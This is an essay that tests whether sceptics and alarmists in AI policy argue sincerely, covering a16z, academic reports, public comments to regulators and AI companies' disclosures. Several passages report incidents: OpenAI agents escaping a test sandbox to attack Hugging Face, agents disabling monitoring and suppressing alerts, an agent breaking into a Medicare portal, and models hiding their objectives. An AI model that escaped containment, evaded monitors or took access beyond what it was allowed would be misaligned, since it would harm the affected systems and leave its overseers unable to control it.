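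Casado has been consistent in public. He made the marginal-risk argument in his 2024 article and again in a later a16z conversation, *To Regulate AI Effectively, Focus on How It's Used*. Between the two, in *The State of American AI Policy* (Casado, Midha and Torenberg, 2025), he discussed how "doomerism" had captured the debate. This consistency is weak evidence of sincerity because all three audiences were public.

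The 2024 article does little to propose a test. It calls for thorough research on marginal risk but doesn't name a study, a deadline or a result that would justify a new law. His firm, a16z, has since been more specific. *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation* suggests that a federal office, consulting independent experts, could test AI for dangerous abilities, such as helping with biological or nuclear attacks or evading human control. This resembles the first of Casper and colleagues' measures, and it counts in the firm's favour because the tests could produce results the firm wouldn't welcome.

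The firm is much less keen on making developers disclose information. Its roadmap suggests they reveal who built a model, when they released it, what period its training data covers, and its intended uses, languages and terms of service. A regulator couldn't tell from this whether the model is dangerous. The firm's stated reason is that startups can't absorb the cost of paperwork as easily as large companies can. That may well be true, but the firm also invests in startups. The roadmap also states that AI creates no net new risk in cybersecurity because it helps defenders as well as attackers, which is one of the claims the proposed tests should check.

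Casado's record looks like that of an advocate with an open interest. He has chosen the evidence that suits his case, as advocates do, but nothing in his record shows that he privately believes something else.

### Seventeen researchers on a high standard of evidence

In 2024 Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*. They argued that risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before policymakers adopt "highly committal policy", which leaves room for cheaper or reversible rules. They also called for a registry, incident reporting and monitoring, and urged policymakers to investigate transparency requirements.

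They proposed four milestones: a classification of risks, research on the marginal risk of each, a classification of possible policies, and a plan for which policies to use in which circumstances. Casper and colleagues object that nobody could tell when these had been met, and that a database of AI risks arguably met the first one before the article appeared. The objection is fair, because a milestone with no clear test for completion can be used to justify waiting indefinitely, even if the people who proposed it don't want that.

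Casper and colleagues also object that five of the 17 authors had company ties that the article didn't disclose, an omission they call a red flag. Joelle Pineau was vice president of AI research at Meta, and Fei-Fei Li, Gaël Varoquaux, Ion Stoica and Percy Liang had co-founded AI or data companies. In October 2024 the authors added a note saying that several of them had unlisted affiliations and were giving their personal views, but it didn't name the people or the companies.

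The article should have listed the ties, since its readers couldn't be expected to know about them. But the omission is weak evidence of bad faith. Some of the ties were easy to find, and Brice's news report on the proposal introduced Li as the founder of World Labs. Industry ties are also very common in the field. Hiscott cites a study of a few leading universities in which 88% of AI faculty had at some point worked for a big technology company or taken its money. If that is typical of sincere researchers, an insincere researcher is at most 100/88, or about 1.14, times as likely to have such a tie. The five ties here deserve more weight, because founding a company or running a research division creates a much stronger interest than an old grant does. Casper and colleagues list no such tie for the other 12 people who signed the same statement.

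The best evidence about this group is a report that some of its members later worked on. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he asked Li and two others for a report on how California should govern AI. Bommasani was one of its two lead writers, and Liang, Dawn Song and Daniel Ho, who had also signed the 2024 article, were senior advisers. In the final version, published in June 2025, Bommasani and colleagues wrote that the evidence that AI could help novices make weapons had grown since their March draft, as had the evidence for loss of control. For example, OpenAI had reported that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats.

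They also explained that evidence needn't mean harm that has already happened, since people can predict that a nuclear weapon would do great damage without watching one explode. They argued for requiring companies to publish information about their systems, protecting whistleblowers, supporting independent evaluation and collecting reports of harm. Most of these proposals overlap with Casper and colleagues' list. They drew on the history of tobacco and oil companies, but said they weren't suggesting that AI companies had the same motives.

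This is roughly how sincere doubters behave. They had asked for evidence, acknowledged it when it came, and supported ways to get more. Li and Liang did so even though both have companies. They developed their view rather than reversing it, since the 2024 article had already favoured incident reporting and the 2025 report still advised policymakers to focus on marginal risk. Casper and colleagues also thank Bommasani and Song for discussing the issues, which suggests that the two sides were listening to each other.

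### Narayanan and Kapoor on probabilities

In their 2024 book *AI Snake Oil*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor write that estimating the probability of a catastrophe from artificial general intelligence "is not meaningful", because there is "no past data to calibrate our predictions". A weather forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain on many days can check whether it rained on about 30% of them. Nobody can check a probability of human extinction this way. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that policymakers shouldn't commit to a policy on the basis of speculative estimates.

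The surveys partly support them. The 2024 adversarial collaboration, for instance, ended with median forecasts of 0.12% and 20%. O'Donovan and colleagues think that asking researchers for probabilities, as surveys such as Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues' *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* do, hides how uncertain and varied those researchers' views are.

But the risk could be high even if the estimates of it are unreliable. Someone who thought 0.12% and 20% equally likely to be right would have to act as if the risk were about 10%. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that treating the two as equally likely is just another guess. That is true, but a government that does nothing is also guessing, because it assumes the risk is too small to justify acting.

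Forecasts about AI's abilities, unlike forecasts of extinction, can be checked fairly soon. In 2025, the median expert in Murphy and colleagues' study gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. This happened in November 2026, with the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Together with the earlier forecasts about the Mathematical Olympiad, this suggests that experts can be badly wrong about AI, mostly by expecting progress to come later than it does. That supports Narayanan and Kapoor's distrust of forecasts, but it doesn't justify being less cautious about AI.

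Neither Narayanan nor Kapoor seems to have an interest that explains the argument. Narayanan signed the 2024 article, but Casper and colleagues don't list him among the five signers with company ties. The two do have a book to sell and a reputation as critics of hype, but the book, *AI Snake Oil*, probably wouldn't help a company sell AI. Kapoor has also worked with Bommasani and others on an index of how much AI companies disclose about their models, which is a practical way to gather evidence.

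In their argument about probability, they don't say what evidence would make them more worried. If no probability of catastrophe can be meaningful, no result could raise it. A judge could fairly ask them a narrower question, such as which behaviour in an AI system would lead them to support a stricter rule. In 2025 they were still describing AI as a "normal" technology, going by O'Donovan and colleagues' account of the term.

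### What the events of 2026 should have changed

According to Bommasani and colleagues, most experts agreed in 2025 that AI models couldn't carry out programming or research projects lasting several days. In November 2026 METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, reported that public models could complete, with about a 50% success rate, some software tasks that would take a skilled person up to 27 hours, or more than three working days. In March 2025 the equivalent figure had been about an hour, on an easier set of tasks. METR estimated that by November 2026 the figure was doubling about every 3.6 months. Anyone whose doubts rested on the models' inability to do long tasks should by now have dropped that reason or narrowed it.

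METR's results show what AI can do, not what harm it has done. An incident in July 2026 is closer to the real evidence that sceptics demand. During a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's AI agents got out of their supposedly isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR investigated in August and found that about 700 agents had joined the attack, and that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored.

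The incident makes it hard to call loss of control purely hypothetical. It doesn't show that AI could kill millions of people, and a sceptic could accept it as a serious security failure without expecting anything worse. A defender of Casado's argument could also say that existing law was enough, since California sued OpenAI over the attack in November, but a lawsuit comes after the damage. Anyone who still said there was no evidence at all would be misrepresenting what is known.

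Two people who follow AI closely responded differently to the year's events. Early in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In November he said he now expected AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030, largely because it had advanced so fast in mathematics. Two weeks later, in a debate that Patel published, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that AI would rapidly improve itself beyond every human expert before 2029. His median date for AI automating all work was 2040.

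Patel passes the updating check because he named the evidence that had changed his mind. But Erdil's longer timeline isn't a sign of insincerity. A computer can check a proof, while much other work has no such test, so someone could be impressed by the mathematics and still expect full automation to take much longer. Erdil also gave numbers and dates, so others can hold him to them. Both men were talking about how soon AI will reach certain abilities, which doesn't settle whether governments should regulate it.

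More of these predictions will soon be testable. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert in spring 2026 thought it would take until 2030 for AI to complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time, while the superforecasters said 2028. METR's November figures are for a 50% success rate, so they alone don't show which group was closer.

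Casado's article and podcast, the two California documents, and Narayanan and Kapoor's book all predate the July incident, so they can't show how their authors responded to it. The worksheet's row for new evidence therefore gets a 1 for the events of 2026.

### What businesses cite when they write to regulators

People who ask for a high standard of evidence might be expected to provide evidence themselves. Anyone can send written comments to a US federal agency that is considering a new rule, so researchers can check whether those who comment do this. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, November 2026) examined comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI from 10 agencies. Of the 13,698 comments collected, 2,664 remained after the researchers removed those under two pages, duplicates from mass campaigns and unreadable files.

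They used an AI model to extract the sources that each comment cited. Checked against comments that the researchers had marked by hand, the model found between 81% and 90% of the citations, and about a fifth of what it extracted was wrong. The researchers then sorted the sources into research articles, legal sources, government documents and websites, and sorted the commenters by the kind of organisation they came from. Longer comments cite more, so they compared comments of equal length:

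| Commenter | Citations compared with businesses | Research articles compared with businesses |
|---|---|---|
| Businesses | 1 | 1 |
| Universities | 2.4 times | About 8 times |
| Civil society groups | 2.3 times | 3.4 times |
| Government bodies | 2.2 times | 5.6 times |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.7 times | No clear difference |
| Individuals | 0.6 times | 0.6 times |

A business comment of typical length cited about four sources, mostly websites. Businesses cited research articles 83% less often than they cited websites, and legal sources 94% less often.

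Tran and colleagues see a deep conflict between this and the industry's calls for evidence-based policy, which they describe as a potential delay tactic. Their data can't show that, because they didn't check which businesses had asked for a high standard of evidence or what the comments argued for. The business category also includes every kind of business that wrote to an agency about AI, not just companies that build frontier models. A cited website may be a blog post or a detailed technical report, and a company may describe its own experience without citing anything. Trade associations, which often speak for businesses, cited over three times as many legal sources as the businesses did, so some companies may rely on them to cite sources.

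Another of their conclusions, that business commenters most often refer to their own research, contradicts their own figures. Businesses were no more likely than other commenters to cite themselves, and only 16% of the research articles they cited were their own, compared with 40% for universities. Businesses stood out because 64% of their self-cited articles had not yet been peer reviewed. A small group of 38 commenters, including universities and civil society groups as well as companies, made more than half of all the self-citations.

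The study counts against the common suspicion that companies overwhelm regulators with technical research in public comments. They mostly did the opposite. To test whether the demand for evidence is sincere, researchers could check whether commenters who ask for a high standard of proof meet it in their own claims, and whether they support rules that would make AI companies produce the missing evidence.

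## Testing claims that alarm about AI is manufactured

A company or campaign group can exaggerate a danger as deliberately as the tobacco firms played one down. Manufacturing alarm means deliberately misrepresenting what is known to make a danger look larger or more certain than it is, in order to serve an interest. Critics have accused AI companies of manufacturing alarm about AI, along with the philanthropists who fund research and campaigns on its risks.

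The five checks apply here too. A company manufacturing doubt questions in public a harm it accepts in private, so the sign of manufactured alarm to look for is a company that warns of a harm in public but shows little concern about it in its internal documents. A false alarm doesn't prove that the alarm was manufactured, because sincere people raise false alarms too. OpenAI withheld the full version of its GPT-2 model in February 2019 for fear of misuse, then released it that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. That is roughly how someone who is sincerely worried should respond to reassuring evidence.

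### Extinction as a distraction

Tobacco companies asked for more research on a harm that was already happening. Kayser-Bril (2026) argues in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* that AI executives instead talk about possible future harms, which makes present ones look small and lets the executives claim that only they can control what they have built. The article appeared in the newsletter of AlgorithmWatch, a group that reports on automated decision-making in Europe.

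The evidence is mostly about timing. In documents from 2016 and 2021, the American government and the European Commission discussed the risks of AI without mentioning the collapse of society. In March 2023, while the EU was negotiating its AI Act, Elon Musk and others signed a letter calling for a pause in training large models, but none of the executives who signed it then paused. In May the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed a statement about extinction. By September the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, was repeating the statement's words and praising the companies' voluntary rules, and she later pushed to weaken much of the Act. Kayser-Bril doubts that the executives planned this together. He thinks it more likely that they noticed how well the story worked and kept telling it.

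In *Reckoning with the Political Economy of AI*, Vertesi, boyd and colleagues (2026) use the word "decoy" for anything that draws attention away from how a few companies and investors are gathering power. They count talk of existential risk as a decoy because it suggests that those companies are the right ones to manage the danger. They say regulation can be a decoy too. In May 2023 Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, asked the US Senate for a new agency that would issue a limited number of licences to AI developers. Vertesi and colleagues compare this to the railway tycoons who helped to write laws that kept newcomers out.

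A third version of the claim is that the alarm is marketing. In the 1970s, IBM's salespeople frightened customers about a rival's computers, and the rival's founder called the tactic "fear, uncertainty and doubt". Kherroubi Garcia (2026) argues in *At the Frontier of Fear, Uncertainty and Doubt* that AI companies now do this with their own products. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic said its Claude Mythos Preview model was too capable to release to everyone, and set up a consortium to prepare the cybersecurity industry for it.

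Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. ChatGPT came out in late 2022, so 2023 was also when many people first had a reason to worry. The EU still adopted the AI Act in 2024, with rules on present harms such as discrimination. The pause letter came from a non-profit, the Future of Life Institute, and neither Altman nor Anthropic's chief executive signed it. Its signatories asked all labs to stop together, so one who kept working while other labs did wasn't contradicting the letter.

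It is also unclear how the distraction would work. Industrial distraction works when two causes compete to explain the same harm. Extinction and biased hiring software are separate problems, so fearing one gives nobody a reason to doubt the other. The distraction would have to use up people's attention. The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in survey experiments with more than 10,000 people, published in 2025. Headlines about AI catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. That doesn't completely clear the companies, because parliaments have limited time, and debating catastrophe could still leave them less of it for immediate harms.

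Vertesi and colleagues' account has a different problem. They say that decoys work whether or not anybody intends them to, so most of what they describe could be true even if every executive were sincere. They also suggest that the companies gain from technical safety work, some kinds of regulation, and even many of their critics' efforts. If asking for rules and opposing them both serve the companies' power, neither is evidence of whether the speaker is sincere. Their point that licences can protect established firms is still a good reason to read licensing proposals closely.

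### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

In November 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist advising President Trump on AI, blamed Americans' distrust of AI on what he called the "Doomer Industrial Complex". Roytburg (2025), in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*, explains that Sacks was relying on Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has mapped hundreds of organisations concerned with existential risk. Weiss-Blatt traces much of their money to a few donors linked to effective altruism, a movement that encourages using evidence and reasoning to do the most good. The donors include Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn of Skype, and Sam Bankman-Fried, who was later convicted over the collapse of his cryptocurrency exchange. She puts the total at more than $1 billion and says that Moskovitz's foundation, Open Philanthropy, gave by far the most.

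The best evidence for this charge is the concentration of funding. A reader who sees worried reports from five institutes may think five independent groups have reached the same conclusion, when one foundation has paid for them all. Weiss-Blatt calls the result a top-down movement rather than a grassroots one.

But the $1 billion went to "study or mitigate" the risk, and much of that work is technical research, some of it at OpenAI and Anthropic. Calling the whole sum "propaganda money", as Sacks does, assumes that the research is propaganda. He also cites a poll in which 83% of people in China, but only 39% in the United States, said that AI's benefits outweigh its harms. The two countries differ in many other ways, including what their newspapers may print, so the gap doesn't show what effect the donors' money had.

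If campaigns about godlike AI had created the distrust, we would expect Americans to fear godlike AI most. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that people worry mainly about cheating, bias and losing their jobs. He is sympathetic to the movement and gave no figures, but people in the survey experiments also worried more about immediate harms. This counts against Kayser-Bril's theory as well as Sacks's, since a successful distraction should have made people think less about bias and jobs.

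The two accusers also disagree about who benefits from the alarm. Kayser-Bril thinks it protects AI companies from regulation, while Sacks thinks it turns the public against them. Sacks has his own stake in the dispute, since he is an investor with close ties to Silicon Valley and has long opposed regulating the industry. His funding figures may still be right, but his interpretation of them deserves the same suspicion as the donors' replies.

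### What developers tell different audiences

AI developers address the public, investors, legislators and courts. They also publish system cards, usually on the day they release a new model, which are technical reports on the model's abilities and faults. As with ExxonMobil, anyone assessing these statements should separate claims about the danger from claims about policy.

| What an outsider observes | What it mainly suggests |
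|---|---|
| Frightening speeches, but calm internal memos | Insincere alarm |
| Frequent warnings about the future, but silence about the company's own failures | Distraction, or fear of lawsuits |
| Support for regulation in general, but opposition to every bill that would bind the company | Insincere lobbying |
| A steady view of the danger, but a policy that changes with the government | Insincere lobbying |
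| The same warnings everywhere, continued development, and support for rules that bind everyone | Sincere belief held under competition |

Anthropic offers the fullest comparison because it had to publish a prospectus before going public in November 2026. It announced its confidential filing on 1 June, and on 4 June it wrote that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development". Stan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO*, reports that within a fortnight both companies had published warnings, released their most powerful models yet and filed to sell shares.

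Anthropic's prospectus warns that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and says that people inside the company share the concern. The State of AI, a small website, argues that this deserves more weight than a speech, because a company is legally liable for what it tells investors. The site says Anthropic's earlier warnings about extinction carried little risk for the company and were even useful as branding.

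The legal argument is weaker than it seems. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, notes that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, has publicly put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%. After that statement, any careful lawyer would want the danger in the prospectus, whether or not the managers believed in it. If 95% of sincere companies and 85% of insincere ones in that position would include the warning, the likelihood ratio in favor of sincerity is only about 1.1.

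Readers of the prospectus disagree about how alarming it is. Nolan calls its risk disclosures perhaps the wildest ever from a company hoping to go public. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who thinks AI could well kill everyone, writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that existential risk comes up only briefly and that the company plays the danger down "quite a lot". A company that was manufacturing alarm would take a softer tone with investors than with the public, but so would a frightened company that wanted to sell shares.

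The length of a company's risk disclosures doesn't show whether its alarm about AI is sincere or manufactured. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counts 69,800 words of risk factors in Anthropic's filing, against 15,600 in Meta's. But the filing from Quantinuum, a quantum computing company, has 50,400, even though its machines aren't generally seen as a threat to humanity.

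The specific admissions are better evidence. According to Nolan, Anthropic told investors that its models write much of its code and increasingly do its safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine that research. It also said that its models had become better at hiding their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well they were aligned "may decline as a result". These statements concern the company's present operations and give customers a reason to hesitate, so a company that was using warnings of extinction purely as advertising would gain little from making them.

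The warnings don't seem to have cost Anthropic much. Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026) reports that the company raised $81.3 billion and that its shares closed 17% above the offer price on their first day. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon has been more expensive. After the company refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, Trump said in February 2026 that he had ordered federal agencies to stop using them. Anthropic was evidently willing to lose business over a principle, but the principle concerned how people use AI, so the dispute is weaker evidence of whether the company really fears extinction.

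OpenAI's record on regulation is less consistent. Altman asked for licences in 2023, under an administration that favoured safety rules. By 2025, as Vertesi and colleagues put it, he had fallen in line with Trump's order to remove barriers to AI. When a senator asked him that May about a heavy-handed system of prior government approval, he said it would be "disastrous". The question was loaded, and he may have thought that licences needn't be heavy-handed. But his enthusiasm for regulation shrank while the evidence of danger grew, so he seems more likely to have been responding to the new president than to new evidence. This suggests that his lobbying was insincere, but it is weak evidence about whether he thinks AI is dangerous.

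Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to California's complaint over the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, but had publicly disclosed only 27 of those incidents.

If that is accurate, the public heard about at most a third of the incidents. An opponent in court chose the figures, and the undisclosed incidents may have been trivial. But a company trying to frighten people would have publicised all 80, so the gap suggests that the company was playing the danger down.

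It also fits part of Kayser-Bril's charge that executives talk freely about distant catastrophes but not about present failures. Florida had accused OpenAI of something similar in June, alleging in *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* that the company hid serious risks of ChatGPT and suppressed internal safety warnings. These are allegations too, and OpenAI says it has built protections for children into the product.

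Some of OpenAI's disclosures don't fit the pattern of manufactured alarm. In October, the company reported that agents inside it had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). A month later, it published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. California is now quoting both disclosures in its lawsuit, which shows why a company might prefer to say less.

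Meta has behaved more like a company in an older industry. In July 2025 it refused to sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, citing legal uncertainty. Less than two weeks later its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns. He could have meant this and still disliked the code. In March 2026, in a lawsuit over whether social media is addictive, experts for Meta and for Google's YouTube argued that the evidence was too weak to blame their products. Kayser-Bril uses the case to contrast the old strategy with the new one. But Meta and Google also build frontier AI, so if alarm is a strategy, AI companies use it for only some of their products.

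### Companies that say they can't stop alone

Critics often ask why anyone who believed that AI might kill everybody would keep building it. Competition is one possible answer. Suppose there is a 10% chance of catastrophe if four equally advanced companies all carry on. If one stopped, the chance might fall only to 9%, because the other three would keep going. A rule that slowed all four might reduce it to 4%. A sincere company could reasonably decide that one percentage point isn't worth giving up its business for, and still strongly want the rule.

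An insincere company can use the same argument, since it is easy to say "we would stop if the others did". The company's response to proposals that would make the others stop is more useful evidence. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators working inside the company but won't slow down unless the whole industry does. The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026) adds that Anthropic is unsure whether its spending on safety will pay off, and stresses the need to keep releasing models to stay competitive. This evidence is consistent with both a sincere belief held under competition and a convenient excuse.

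Someone judging these claims can learn more from a leaked draft of a bill that Anthropic wanted Congress to pass. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, describes it as a variation on the FRONTIER Act, a bill already before Congress, stronger in some ways and weaker in others. It would also have overridden so much state law that he wasn't sure it was better than passing nothing.

An honest company might want one national standard because complying with fifty sets of rules is expensive, but a company that wanted weaker rules would also ask Congress to override the states. One way to test which motive matters more to Anthropic is to ask whether it would support the stronger parts of its draft without the clause that overrides state law. If its main concern is the danger, it should say yes, perhaps grudgingly. If it would rather have no bill, its lobbying is less sincere than its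 warnings suggest.

### Safety groups and academics

The donors Weiss-Blatt describes may have shaped the debate even if everyone they funded was sincere. Holman and Bruner showed with heart drugs that a funder can tilt a field by backing people who already agree, and a foundation that worries about extinction will naturally fund researchers who share that worry. This is the most plausible form of the second accusation, and it means that the number of papers expressing alarm is poor evidence of how worried researchers would be without the funding.

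A list of grants doesn't show how large the effect of funding is. To measure it, a researcher could repeat Barnes and Bero's passive smoking study on reviews of AI risk, using Weiss-Blatt's map to help identify the funded authors.

People who accuse others of raising false alarms also have funders. Vertesi and colleagues acknowledge support from the Sloan Foundation and from British public research money, and neither source has an obvious stake in their conclusion. AlgorithmWatch depends on people caring about the present harms it reports on, which is a mild reason to expect it to resent competition for public attention, but hardly a reason to dismiss its argument.

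On the other checks, the worried researchers do fairly well. In the adversarial collaboration Open Philanthropy funded, the concerned group lowered its median forecast of catastrophe and named checkable results that would lower it further. Someone manufacturing alarm would have good reason not to name such results, because each uneventful year would then weaken their case. But an activist who says that extinction is certain and treats every new model as proof would fail the same check that the tobacco companies failed.

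It also matters whether people voice the concern against their own interests. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio won the Turing Award, the field's highest honour, for helping to develop the methods behind modern AI. In 2023 he began warning that those methods could lead to catastrophe, which meant questioning his life's work. He didn't need the attention. LawZero, the safety non-profit he launched in 2025, has taken money from Tallinn and Open Philanthropy, which ties him to the donors on Weiss-Blatt's list. But he began his public warnings two years before the launch, so the money can't easily explain them.

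Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, about ten weeks before the company's shares began trading. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) reports that he said the leading labs were "gambling with our lives". He presumably gave up a good salary, though he also gained a lot of publicity. Coxon had joined Anthropic only that year, attracted by its reputation for safety, so he was probably worried already, and his alarm isn't independent evidence of the danger.

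Coxon is a better witness on whether his colleagues mean what they say, because he had worked with them and no longer had a reason to flatter them. The State of AI reports his view that the company's safety work is sincere but hard to protect while competitors keep advancing. His account supports the idea that at least the staff he knew were sincere in their beliefs while working under competitive pressure.

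Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic safety researcher who stayed, then put the chance that AI kills humanity within a decade at more than 10%. He said this just before a share sale, so the claim that he was helping his employer assumes that frightening investors is good for business. Anyone who believes this has to explain why companies in other industries have so rarely tried it. Even the nuclear industry, as Kayser-Bril points out, always played down its risks.

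### Knowledge that companies keep to themselves

Alondra Nelson, who once ran the White House's science office, told an audience in Seattle that large AI companies spread ignorance in the same way as tobacco and fossil fuel firms (Society + Technology at UW, 2025). She calls this "algorithmic agnotology", and her account doesn't depend on whether executives are frightened. In Harvard's announcement of a later lecture, *The 2026 History of Science Frederick A. Jakobiec Public Lecture* (2026), she defines the term as exploiting technical complexity to hide who is accountable and to make it seem natural that nobody can understand digital systems.

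Nelson's argument rests on the difference between epistemic uncertainty, which more research could resolve, and stochastic uncertainty, which is about things nobody can know in advance. Nobody can predict the next toss of a fair coin, but anyone who kept a record can count the heads in the last hundred tosses. Likewise, a developer can't predict exactly what an agent will do on its next run, but it can count how often its agents broke out of their tests last year. Nelson argues that AI companies blur the two kinds of uncertainty, so that something they have chosen not to reveal sounds like something nobody could know.

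A judge who hears that AI is unpredictable can therefore ask which uncertainty the speaker means and who already has the answer. A company that has the relevant logs isn't uncertain in the same way as an outsider. Some of the uncertainty is real, because researchers often can't explain why a model did something even when they have all the records. Nelson's distinction helps most with simple counts and dates, such as those in an Australian case from 2026.

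Before dawn on 19 June, an OpenAI agent that had been asked to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in parliament to reconstruct what happened next:

- By 12 August, OpenAI's security staff had recorded the breach, after a review covering "billions" of agent runs.
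- On 10 September, they emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible, at an address meant for tips from the public.
- On 11 September, nearly 36 hours later, the agency's staff noticed the email.
- Nine days after OpenAI sent the email, the prime minister's office had heard.

Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, announced the breach on 23 September. Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026) says that OpenAI waited nearly three months to disclose it. That period runs from the breach to the email, but OpenAI doesn't seem to have known about the breach for all of it. Its slowness to look was a failure of monitoring. It withheld knowledge only after its staff had recorded the breach, when they kept it from the victim for at least 29 days.

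Four weeks is hard to justify for one email. OpenAI may have wanted to be sure of the facts. Companies also normally keep a security flaw quiet until somebody has fixed it, but that is a reason to tell the system's owner sooner. OpenAI published a report on the Hugging Face attack during those weeks, on 26 August. In its email to the agency, OpenAI was fairly frank about what the agent had done, although it presented the matter as a "security vulnerability". The Australian government was slow too, and delay often comes from ordinary disorganisation.

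The harm was small. Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026) quotes the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, as saying that the agent had seen only "aggregated medical statistics" and no personal records. An agent that had broken into a government website by itself would still have been an ideal story for a company that wanted to scare people about rogue AI, but OpenAI didn't use it. This and the incidents OpenAI left out of its public count make manufactured alarm a poor explanation of how it behaves when its own systems go wrong.

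### What the California suit could bring out

Almost everything known about the companies' sincerity comes from leaks or from what they have chosen to say. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed a suit on 16 November that could change this for OpenAI. It accuses the company of misleading the public about its safety practices and calls its conduct a public nuisance. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that Bonta considers the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" and argues that nobody outside the company can know how extensive the problem is, because OpenAI hasn't been open about it. OpenAI replies that every major lab faces the same challenge, and that it has published detailed reports and an independent investigation since the attack.

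Bonta's office had already subpoenaed OpenAI on 30 September. If the case goes ahead, the state can demand internal emails and question executives under oath, but the public may not see what it obtains. The tobacco papers became public because the 1998 settlements required it, and a settlement with OpenAI could easily leave its files closed. A court might also seal documents that describe security weaknesses.

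Anyone who plans to use such documents should write down what would change their mind before any appear. A plan to talk about extinction so that legislators would ignore present harms would be strong evidence for Kayser-Bril's charge, especially if the planners also wrote that they thought the risk was negligible. Proof that executives knew about the other incidents while assuring the public that testing was safe would point to concealment. If the memos express as much fear as the speeches, OpenAI will look sincere about the danger but will find it harder to explain why it tested its agents the way it did.
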